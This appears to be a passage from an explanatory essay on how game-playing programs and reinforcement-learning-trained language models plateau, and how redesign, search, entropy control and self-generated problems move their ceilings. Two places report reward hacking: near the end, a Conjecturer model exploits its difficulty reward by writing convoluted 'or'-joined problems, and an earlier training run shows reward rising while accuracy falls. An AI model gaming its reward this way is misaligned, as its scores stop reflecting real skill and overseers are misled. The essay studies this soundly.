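| Raw board, 1991 | 40 | 200,000 | 1 | About equal to Neurogammon |
| 1.0, 1991 | 80 | 300,000 | 1 | Lost 13 points in 51 games against experts |
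| 2.0, 1992 | 80 | 800,000 | 2 | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1, 1993 | 80 | 1.5 million | 2 | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0, 1995 | 80 | 1.5 million | 3 | About 0.07 to 0.08 points per game better than 2.1 |
| 3.1, 1998 | 160 | Over 6 million | 3 | Lost 8 points in 100 games |

At a depth of 2, the program also considers the opponent's possible replies to its own move.

Two of these steps each come close to isolating a single cause. Version 2.1 had the same network size and search depth as 2.0 but almost twice the training. Version 3.0 had as much training as 2.1 but searched one turn deeper, which brought the gain of 0.07 to 0.08 points per game.

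The effect of the extra training is harder to judge because the matches were short. If the result of a single game typically varies by 3 points, the average over 40 games is uncertain by 3/√40, or about half a point, which is more than the difference of 0.16 points per game between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

Experts get a more precise measure from *rollouts*, in which a program plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice. By this measure, TD-Gammon 2.1 lost 0.163 points per game through poor moves, and version 3.1 lost 0.050. A program's misjudgements can distort its rollouts, though Tesauro notes that experts trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts almost completely.

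TD-Gammon's network with 80 hidden units stopped improving after about 1.5 million games. Later versions got past that level with a deeper search and then a larger network, without a new learning rule. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the program with a shallow search eventually played better than the best human players.

The hand-made features are better evidence that human redesign helped, but they were not the only change in version 1.0. It also had twice as many hidden units as the raw-board network and trained on 50% more games. Raw-board networks had improved a lot with size and training, so part of the gain credited to the features may have come from more compute.

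Researchers can also easily credit the wrong part of a design. Pollack and Blair reproduced some of TD-Gammon's success with a network of about 4,000 weights and no reinforcement learning. They used hill-climbing, which makes small random changes and keeps those that help the network win. They concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success largely to backgammon itself and to learning by self-play. Tesauro had already pointed out that the game's dice help by forcing a program to explore positions it would otherwise avoid.

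### Fifty times less computation in Go

David Wu's 2019 paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which introduced KataGo, measures how much redesign reduced the compute needed for training. KataGo passed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo took 74 GPU-years, roughly fifty times as many.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time from shorter training runs.

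| Technique | How it works | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search sizes | Most moves in self-play get a quick search, so games finish sooner; only the moves with a full search train the policy | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration | The search must give some visits to moves it would neglect, but training ignores visits that turn out to be wasted | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Some layers combine information from the whole board instead of small patches | 1.60 times |
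| Predicting the reply | The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | The network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board, and the final margin | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs | The network receives facts such as which stones are close to capture | 1.55 times |

Predicting territory gives the network more to learn from than one result per game, because a finished game of Go also shows who owns each of the 361 points. If a player loses because one corner collapsed, these labels identify the corner, while the result records only the loss.

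The six factors multiply to about 9. The first four techniques could apply to many games and account for a factor of 3.6, while the last two depend on knowledge of Go and account for 2.6. A factor of more than 5 remains unexplained. Some of it may come from other settings and faster software, and the techniques may help more over a long run than they did in the shorter test runs.

Wu's result supports a weaker claim, that the new design needed far less compute to reach its playing strength. ELF OpenGo had already reached the same strength with the older design and more compute. The saved compute could also be used to make a program stronger. A fifty-fold saving is about 1.7 factors of ten, which would add about 850 Elo at the rate Jones found in Hex but only about 370 at the rate Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four. These rates may not apply exactly to Go, but they show why a large gain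 in efficiency can produce either a large or a modest gain in rating.

### KataGo's public run

In November 2020, KataGo's developers opened a public training run, continuing from where the previous one ended in June. More than 1,400 volunteers have since contributed over 95 million training games. The developers kept changing the design during the run.

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
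| 2021 | New search algorithm | About 75 Elo with the same networks |
| January 2022 | A 60-block network takes over self-play from a 40-block one | No rating change stated |
| March 2022 | Graph search | From nothing to nearly 100 Elo, depending on hardware and thinking time |
| March 2022 | Retuned search settings and a new rule for trying unexplored moves | Perhaps 15 to 40 Elo |
| January 2023 | Nested-block architecture | As strong as the 60-block networks, and faster on many computers |
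| May 2024 | Larger nested network, with 28 blocks instead of 18 | Expected to be stronger than the 18-block networks even in equal time |
| March 2026 | A 28-block network from outside contributors, with a new optimiser | No rating change stated |
| April 2026 | A still larger network from outside contributors, with 40 nested blocks | The run's strongest reliably rated network |
| Summer 2026 | Transformer networks | Stronger analysis at the same search size, by a vendor's account |

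The changes to search provide the clearest evidence in this record, because the developers could test the old and new versions with the same trained network. KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* release notes describe graph search, which analyses a position once even when two different sequences of moves lead to it, where a search tree would analyse it twice. Merging positions takes some care in Go, because the rules against repeating a position can make a move legal after one sequence and illegal after the other.

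The gains from the three search changes add up to 90 to 215 Elo, with no further training of the network. This total is rough because the developers measured the changes on different computers and their effects may overlap. Faster software also helped: one new way of running the network was often 1.5 times as fast as the alternatives on powerful GPUs, without any change to the network or the search.

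The run's rating games give both players the same number of visits (positions searched) per move, because the volunteers' computers differ too much for equal thinking time to be fair. This favours large networks, which take longer to evaluate each position. KataGo's developers warn about this and estimate that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo. By that estimate, if a new network leads an old one by 300 Elo at equal visits but runs at half the speed, its lead at equal thinking time is only 50 to 150 Elo.

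With this correction, the nested-block architecture looks better than it does on a graph of ratings. In a nested block, the network compresses its data, passes the compressed version through several layers and expands it again, so the extra layers need less computation. The first such network only matched the 60-block networks in strength. As a rough illustration, though, if it ran 1.5 times as fast, it would gain about 0.6 of a doubling in speed, or 90 to 145 Elo at equal time. The developers also found that the new architecture learned faster.

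The 28-block network of 2024 improved mostly through more compute. It ran about as slowly as the old 60-block networks, but early tests suggested that its greater accuracy more than made up for the lost speed.

The outside contributors' network of March 2026 comes closer to a controlled experiment. A contributor known as hzy, supported by the company ZhiziGo, trained it with a new optimiser. It has the same number of blocks and the same width as the run's own 28-block networks, and it learned mostly from the run's public games. Any advantage over those networks would therefore have to come mainly from how it learned, rather than from its size or more self-play. The optimiser might not account for all of that advantage, because contributors may also have cut the learning rate, which can produce a sudden jump in strength by itself.

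The larger network that followed in April is harder to interpret because it was also trained on additional data. The developers began using it for self-play, so a design from outside the run now generates the games the run learns from.

Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, came next. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says switching to KataGo's strongest transformer made its analysis much stronger, with fewer misread fights, at nearly the same speed. The company made this claim in a notice to customers, without ratings or test games, so it is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

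In 2021 the developers fixed a fault that they believed had been limiting the variety of self-play games. They expected the fix to improve long-term learning, especially on small boards. A program that monitored only its own rating would have had no obvious sign of the fault.

The record shows that redesign repeatedly made KataGo stronger, and it gives a fair idea of how much the changes to search added. It does not show that KataGo stopped improving between redesigns. Volunteers supplied games throughout, and the older 40-block network continued to train on the new data after the 60-block network took over self-play.

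### Chess after AlphaZero

DeepMind ended AlphaZero's chess training in 2017 and never released the program. Two open projects, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, continued to develop chess programs. Leela Chess Zero copied AlphaZero's method and learned from games that volunteers' computers played. Stockfish, which AlphaZero had beaten, relied on handwritten code to search for moves and evaluate positions.

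In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, known as NNUE, to evaluate positions. The idea came from shogi programs. The network is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. The developers reported that the first version with the network played its predecessor in pairs of games, swapping colours between games, and won at least ten times as many pairs as it lost.

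Stockfish's developers have since trained its networks on open data from Leela, which learned by self-play and has a very different design. The 2024 announcement of Stockfish 17 calls that data essential for the training.

Leela's developers also changed its architecture from convolutional networks to transformers. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), who worked on this change, report in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that their network outperformed AlphaZero in playing strength and puzzle solving with an eighth of the computation. They stress the importance of how the network represents the relationships between squares, so replacing one standard type of network with another does not explain the gain.

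Most changes to Stockfish are much smaller. Anyone can submit a patch, a proposed change to the code, to a public testing system called Fishtest. Volunteers' computers then play the patched version against the current one. A typical test compares two hypotheses, that the patch adds nothing and that it adds 2 Elo. As the results come in, the system calculates

LLR = ln( probability of these results if the patch adds 2 Elo / probability if it adds 0 )

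The patch passes if the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches +2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. These thresholds, ±ln(0.95/0.05), keep the chance of a wrong result to about 5% under either hypothesis. The test ends quickly for a clearly good or bad patch but needs many games for a borderline one.

Even in the typical case, testing a gain of 2 Elo takes around 80,000 games on average if half the games are draws. Such a gain raises the expected score from 50% to only 50.29%, and individual results vary enough to make that difference hard to detect in fewer games. The real system scores game pairs and uses a slightly different Elo scale, but the order of magnitude is similar.

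A patch that passes in fast games must pass again in slower ones. A worthless patch has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing each stage, so it has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of passing both, compared with 1 in 40 for the 400-game test described earlier. Patches that only simplify the code go through a different test, which has to rule out a loss of more than a point or two.

Small improvements to the chess program Stockfish add up. Version 17 gained up to 46 Elo over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost. If gains simply added together, 23 patches worth 2 Elo each would produce that increase. The developers also estimate that upgrading from version 14 lets users analyse a game at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. On that measure, the upgrade was worth more than two and a half doublings of computer speed.

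Each Stockfish patch is tested in games against the version without it under the same conditions, so Stockfish's record is solid evidence that new design can improve a program on fixed hardware. Volunteers supply a lot of compute, but most of it goes into finding out which ideas work.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until the piece fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. A good Stratego player also has to bluff, but bluffs become less effective the more often the player uses them. Self-play can easily cycle through strategies that each beat the one before, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

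DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) dealt with the circling through *regularisation*, a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, the method adds the penalty to the game, trains until play settles, then makes the resulting policy the new reference and starts again. DeepNash hardly searched ahead, because DeepMind (2022) judged that the tree search used in chess and Go could not scale to Stratego.

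DeepMind reported that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by then. They built a new program called Ataraxos. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that their work appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

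| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | Almost none | Up to 40 turns ahead |
| Results at the world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The figure for DeepNash's cost depends on one researcher's memory of how long its training took. Cheaper hardware and faster software explain part of the difference in cost between DeepNash and Ataraxos, but Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games.

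Ataraxos played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15 games, drew four and lost one. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could study the program during the series. That should have helped him, since he knew that Ataraxos did not adapt.

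Sokota and colleagues kept the penalty but used random play as the reference for moves and reduced the penalty gradually over the run. They also made large updates early, while the penalty was strong, and smaller ones later. If an update is too large for the penalty, each player overreacts to the other's latest strategy and the circling returns. If the penalty falls too quickly, the *policy entropy*, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choices, collapses, and a Stratego player with very low entropy is predictable. The researchers found that a program whose entropy had collapsed improved quickly at first but then had little capacity left to learn.

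The researchers also trained only on moves whose results differed a lot from what the network had expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, raised the program's final strength. They then tested removing this filter, the falling learning rate and the falling penalty one at a time, and each removal affected performance. They credit the learning-rate schedule in particular with preventing a plateau late in training. Because they did not retune the other settings after each removal, the tests do not show how well the alternatives could have done.

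The other large change was a workable search. A second network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements from these predictions, plays out the candidate moves in each one and averages the results. It then uses the averages like new training data to make one extra update to its policy, for the current move only.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
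|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| 200 playouts, 10 turns deep | 2,169 |
| 1,000 playouts, 40 turns deep | 2,218 |
| The same, but guessing hidden pieces as if the opponent played at random | 2,148 |
| The same, but without a penalty for departing from the trained policy | 1,733 |

Search added 123 Elo, but a badly designed search would have made the program much worse. Most of the program's strength seems to come from training. In Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network beat three of the four top-ranked players without any search. It scored 55% against Niemeijer. A version with search scored 67% against him in a second series, although he had learned something about its style by then.

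Ataraxos and DeepNash did not play each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match and offered to build the software for it, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The two programs therefore have to be compared by their results against human opponents. Niemeijer beat DeepNash at the 2023 championship.

Stratego is the strongest evidence here that redesign matters. DeepNash lost to most of the top players it met, while a new design with a far smaller budget beat the best of them. But these results do not show that DeepNash had reached a plateau, or what another few months of training would have done. The new design is also limited because its search imitates a single training update, so extra computing time can improve a move only so far. Sokota and colleagues think that going further will take a more sophisticated search.

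The same techniques also produced the strongest programs for *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game. People still had to adjust the networks and settings for each game, but did not have to invent a new method every time. Even if progress depends on human ideas, each narrow system does not necessarily need its own.

### Whether the redesign needed people

People made nearly all of these changes, but that does not show that people were needed. No machine was attempting the same work, so the engineers' work cannot be compared with a machine's.

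Some of the changes required little insight. A program could have followed a rule to add hidden units to TD-Gammon or enlarge KataGo's networks. Tesauro suggested in 1995 that a network might grow during training, so that nobody would have to restart training to get a larger one. Fishtest already tunes many of Stockfish's numerical settings automatically. It shifts a group of settings slightly at random, plays that version against one with the opposite shifts, and moves the settings towards the winner.

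Wu's territory prediction used the way people score Go, and the training method in Ataraxos came from several years of mathematical work on games with hidden information. A search over numerical settings could not have found either, because neither existed as a setting until someone thought of it. A machine that replaced the engineers would have to write new code and have some way to judge which changes were worth trying.

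Fishtest shows why the second ability matters. It tests every patch the same way, so a machine could submit patches on equal terms with people. But each test takes around 80,000 games, whether the patch passes or fails. If one idea in ten is worth 2 Elo, finding an improvement takes about 800,000 games. If a machine makes random edits and only one in a thousand helps, finding an improvement takes about 80 million games, close to the total that KataGo's volunteers have played since 2020. The comparison is loose because test games of chess are much quicker than KataGo's training games.

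The published records also leave out most of the ideas that failed, so the engineers' guesses look better than they were. To replace these engineers, a machine would only need to guess about as well as they actually did, or to test each idea with few enough resources that it could make up for worse guesses by trying more of them.

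## Reinforcement learning on language models and its ceiling

A large language model is a general system that learns to predict text from a vast range of human writing and can then translate, write programs and answer questions about history. Developers often train such a model further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. This training has a narrow target, and its learning curve flattens much as a game program's does.

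The model starts reinforcement learning with what it has already learned from human text, whereas AlphaZero started from random play. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model of this kind, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to learn from text, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Companies have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI increased its use more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

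Reinforcement learning can train a broadly capable language model on a narrow set of tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

### One training step

The training program gives the model a question and samples a group of answers, often 16. Each answer is a chain of reasoning that ends in a result. A *verifier*, which is a program or rule that checks whether an answer succeeded, then assigns the rewards. In mathematics it compares the result with the known one, and in code it runs tests. GRPO, the standard algorithm, turns each reward into an advantage:

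advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +3.87. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers with positive advantages and lowers it in the others. A limit on how far one update can move a token's probability keeps training stable.

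When a group is unanimous, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups cause the stalled runs described earlier. How often they occur depends on how hard the question is for the model.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that all 16 answers get the same reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
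| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |

With a fixed set of questions, the training signal therefore runs out. The model masters the easier questions, which then stop teaching it anything. It almost never finds an answer to the hardest ones by chance, just as random play almost never finds a reward in Montezuma's Revenge.

A reward can also rise without any gain in skill. *What Broke & Why* (Verma) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

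### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who wrote *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how these runs flatten. In most of their experiments they trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of its answers that were right, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

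reward gained = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is.

In this example, whose numbers are mostly made up, two recipes (complete sets of design choices) start at a pass rate of 35% and have a B of 2. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 52% and makes half of its possible gain in 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 61% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half of its possible gain. At 8,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C for the slow recipe is 0.5, so its gain is 26/(1 + 0.5²) = 20.8 points and its pass rate is 55.8%.

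| GPU-hours | Quick recipe, ceiling 52% | Slow recipe, ceiling 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| 2,000 | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| 4,000 | 48.6% | 48.0% |
| 8,000 | 51.0% | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 51.7% | 59.5% |
| 32,000 | 51.9% | 60.6% |

Anyone who compared the recipes at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse one. The practical reason to fit the curve is that it can reveal a low ceiling before the run reaches it. In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the fit closely predicted the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 64.5%. A power law, the usual formula for learning from text, did much worse on the same data and predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%.

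### What moved the ceiling

The researchers changed one design choice at a time and refitted the curve. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, so they treated differences of less than about 2 points as noise.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% | Not the main effect |
| A different loss formula (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | CISPO was also faster than DAPO in a later test |
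| More questions in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| A much larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model's best result with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating answers and updating the weights in parallel, with less waiting | About the same | Much faster |
| A different way of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |
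| 8 to 32 answers per question, with the total number fixed | About the same | About the same |

The most surprising gain, about nine points in pass rate, came from more precise arithmetic. One group of processors generates the answers and another calculates the updates. Because the two groups run different software, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Rounding had widened this mismatch and lowered the pass rate, but no one could have identified that cause from the flat curve alone.

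Some choices are hard to classify. Khatri and colleagues classify the choice of which questions to repeat as mainly affecting speed. Yet the fitted ceiling rose when they permanently removed every question that the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time. It also rose when they left unanimous groups out of the calculation.

They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Most variants reached nearly the same ceiling as the full recipe. Going back to the DAPO loss, which had lowered the ceiling a lot in the earlier comparison, now mainly slowed training. Even the precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, although it still helped a larger one. Several of the choices probably correct overlapping faults, so removing one has little effect when most of the others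 are in place.

It is harder to tell whether a curve has a ceiling at all. Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs. One was the same S-shaped curve, and the other was a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. A ceiling estimated before the curve bends therefore depends mostly on the chosen formula. The 100,000 GPU-hour run is better evidence because it continued well into the flat part of its curve.

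Even in that case, the 64.5% ceiling is specific to one model, one set of questions and one training recipe. A larger model scored higher on the same problems, so the limit came from the system's design.

### Entropy collapse

Many of these runs share a symptom. The model becomes more and more certain of each next token until its 16 answers to a question are nearly the same. Policy entropy, which also collapsed in some of the Stratego runs, makes this precise. For one token it is

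H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers every possible next token and p is its probability. A model that is evenly split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy is 0.06. Researchers average this over all the tokens in the model's answers.

The experiments in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covered 11 models from four families and three training algorithms. Entropy fell by 73% within the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and 76% of the eventual improvement came in the same period. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiments, found that one formula described the relation between entropy and performance R:

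R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b are fitted to each run. When the entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1, so performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. For example, if a is 0.1 and b is 0.7, the ceiling is 0.6.

| Entropy H | e^H | Performance R |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 42.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 58.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 60.0% |

At an entropy of 0.1, this model has only about one point left to gain, however long the training continues.

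Entropy falls when training raises the probability of a likely token, and it tends to rise when training favours an unlikely one. In a model that is already fairly good, the likely tokens mostly lead to right answers, so entropy falls overall. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse, and that how it unfolds also depends on the limit on each update, the reuse of answers from older versions of the model and the variety of the training questions.

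The formula doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned the right answers ought to be more certain of them, so entropy and errors would fall together anyway. Cui and colleagues ran a better test by preventing the collapse and checking whether performance improved. They did this by limiting updates on the tokens that lower entropy most. verl's *Recipe*, a page of documentation for a training library, reports that their methods beat ordinary GRPO by 2.0% on average for a model with 7 billion weights and by 6.4% for one with 32 billion. On two sets of difficult competition problems, the larger model's gain over GRPO was about 15%. So low entropy seems to hold these runs back, and the ceiling of b − a applies only to recipes that do nothing to prevent it.

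But keeping entropy up is not enough to keep a model improving. A common remedy called Clip-Higher lets an update raise a token's probability by more than it could lower it, which helps unlikely tokens recover. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), this prevents entropy from collapsing, but performance still stalls later. Entropy can also grow too high, making the model's choices so random that noise obscures the training signal. The Stratego program Ataraxos needed a similar balance.

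### New abilities or better use of old ones

If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, improvement stops once the model reliably produces the best of them. Researchers disagree about how well this describes actual training.

Most of the argument uses a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then for that problem

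pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, its pass@100 is 63% and its pass@1024 is almost 100%. Pass@k therefore measures how reliable a model is when k is low, and how many problems it can solve at all when k is high.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but as the number of attempts rose to 256 or more, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that training helps a model find solutions in fewer attempts but does not give it reasoning abilities that the original lacked.

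Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model (1.5 billion weights) on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, much longer than usual. To keep it learning, they controlled its entropy, penalised it for drifting from a reference policy and periodically reset that policy. They reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model. The two studies used different tasks and amounts of training, so both results could be right.

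A high pass@k can also overstate what the original model understands. The problems in AIME, an American school competition that many of these studies use, have whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, a program that guessed at random would get 64% of them right at least once. Language models don't guess evenly, but they can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Wen and colleagues in which checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison.

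Cheng and colleagues' experiments support parts of both positions. In their most common result, especially in mathematics, training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The training data also mattered, since adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of programming contests.

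They also compared the methods that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. A language model extracted and grouped the methods. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the idea of sharpening. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question. For one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, a much faster way to find an item in an ordered list.

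Methods missing from the original model's answers are weak evidence that training added new abilities. If the original model uses a method 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of 16 answers will use it. The original Qwen model also used binary search on a different question, so it already knew the technique and learned during training when to use it.

To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues propose that training mainly changes how often the model chooses each of its existing methods. They prove that this can raise or lower pass@k without adding any method. On a test with two problems, for example, training might raise the chance of solving the easy one from 50% to 90% per attempt, while the hard one depends on a rare method.

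| What happens to the rare method | Hard problem, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training suppresses it | 1% → 0.01% | 25.5% → 45% | 100% → 55% |
| Training favours it | 0.01% → 1% | 25% → 45.5% | 55% → 100% |

At 1,024 attempts, one model seems to have lost an ability and the other to have gained one, although the runs look equally successful by their pass@1 scores alone.

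I think this makes the dispute less important than it seems. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the original model could in principle solve everything. Whether training "adds" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. For someone limited to 100 attempts, a method whose success rate rises from 0.01% to 1% is new in practice. The increase can also help further training. The model can learn from a question only if at least one answer in the group succeeds, so when a rare method becomes common enough to earn rewards, the model can start learning from questions it could not learn from before.

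### Models that set their own problems

Language models eventually stop learning from a fixed set of questions, so several groups have tried having models write new ones. In board games, self-play automatically supplies an opponent of the right strength. The usual equivalent for language models is to have one copy write problems and another try to solve them. Three studies from 2026 followed such methods long enough to see where the gains stop, but their explanations differ.

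The simplest method is limited by its goal, which is to imitate an existing dataset. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 conversations from such a dataset and no verifier. In each round, the model writes its own replies to the prompts and is trained to prefer the dataset's replies to its own. The model competes with its previous version, but once its replies resemble the dataset's, it has no difference left to learn from.

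For an earlier method of this type, Li and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the remaining gap between the model and the dataset shrinks by at least a fixed fraction every round. If the gap halves each round, the first three rounds close 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the original gap. Measured gains also shrank quickly. The average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on four general tests rose by 2.4 points in round one, 0.7 in round two and 0.4 in round three, then stayed roughly flat through round six. More rounds of the same kind presumably wouldn't raise the score much further, but a better dataset might.

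*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that the model itself creates. A Generator writes a user's request, a list of software tools and the correct call to one or more of them, and a Solver must produce the same call. The Generator's reward is highest when the Solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of its attempts, because much easier or harder tasks would teach the Solver little. If all eight attempts fail, the Generator gets no reward for difficulty, since the task may be faulty.

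| Model | Average score before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 44.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 36.1% | 40.5% |

In a longer test of five rounds, the smaller models peaked around the third round and then stayed level or got slightly worse, while the Qwen model with 3 billion weights was still improving at the end. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute the plateau to the small models' limited capacity, which would mean that larger models plateau later. They also suggest that the Generator and Solver settle into a balance in which neither pushes the other to improve further.

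That may be right, but five short rounds are weak evidence. The larger model also gained much less in the first three rounds, so it could have kept rising because it was improving more slowly. After three rounds it was less than a point ahead of the model half its size, and the gap should be wider if size set the ceiling. The design also mattered, since the 1.5-billion-weight model's final score was 6.2 points lower when the Generator stayed fixed and 17.4 points lower when the Generator and Solver shared weights.

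### Two ways for the loop to break

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of the three experiments and attributes the plateau to faults in the training loop. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The model had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning on Lean.

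In each round, a Solver attempts every statement eight times. For each one it has not yet proved, a Conjecturer writes an easier, related problem, and the Solver tries that too. The Conjecturer's reward depends on how often the Solver succeeds:

| Solver's success on the new problem | Conjecturer's reward for difficulty |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| Among the easiest 30% in the round | 0 |
| Otherwise, a success rate of s | 1 − s |

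A problem that the Solver proves in two of its eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. Over a long run, the Conjecturer learned to exploit this reward by writing problems with long, convoluted conclusions, most of them made of several alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually took this form, compared with less than 10% of the original statements. These problems were hard enough to earn a reward, and the Solver could prove many of them, but they did little to help it prove the original statements.

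To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, another copy of the language model, which scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's total reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. With the Guide, the problems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals.

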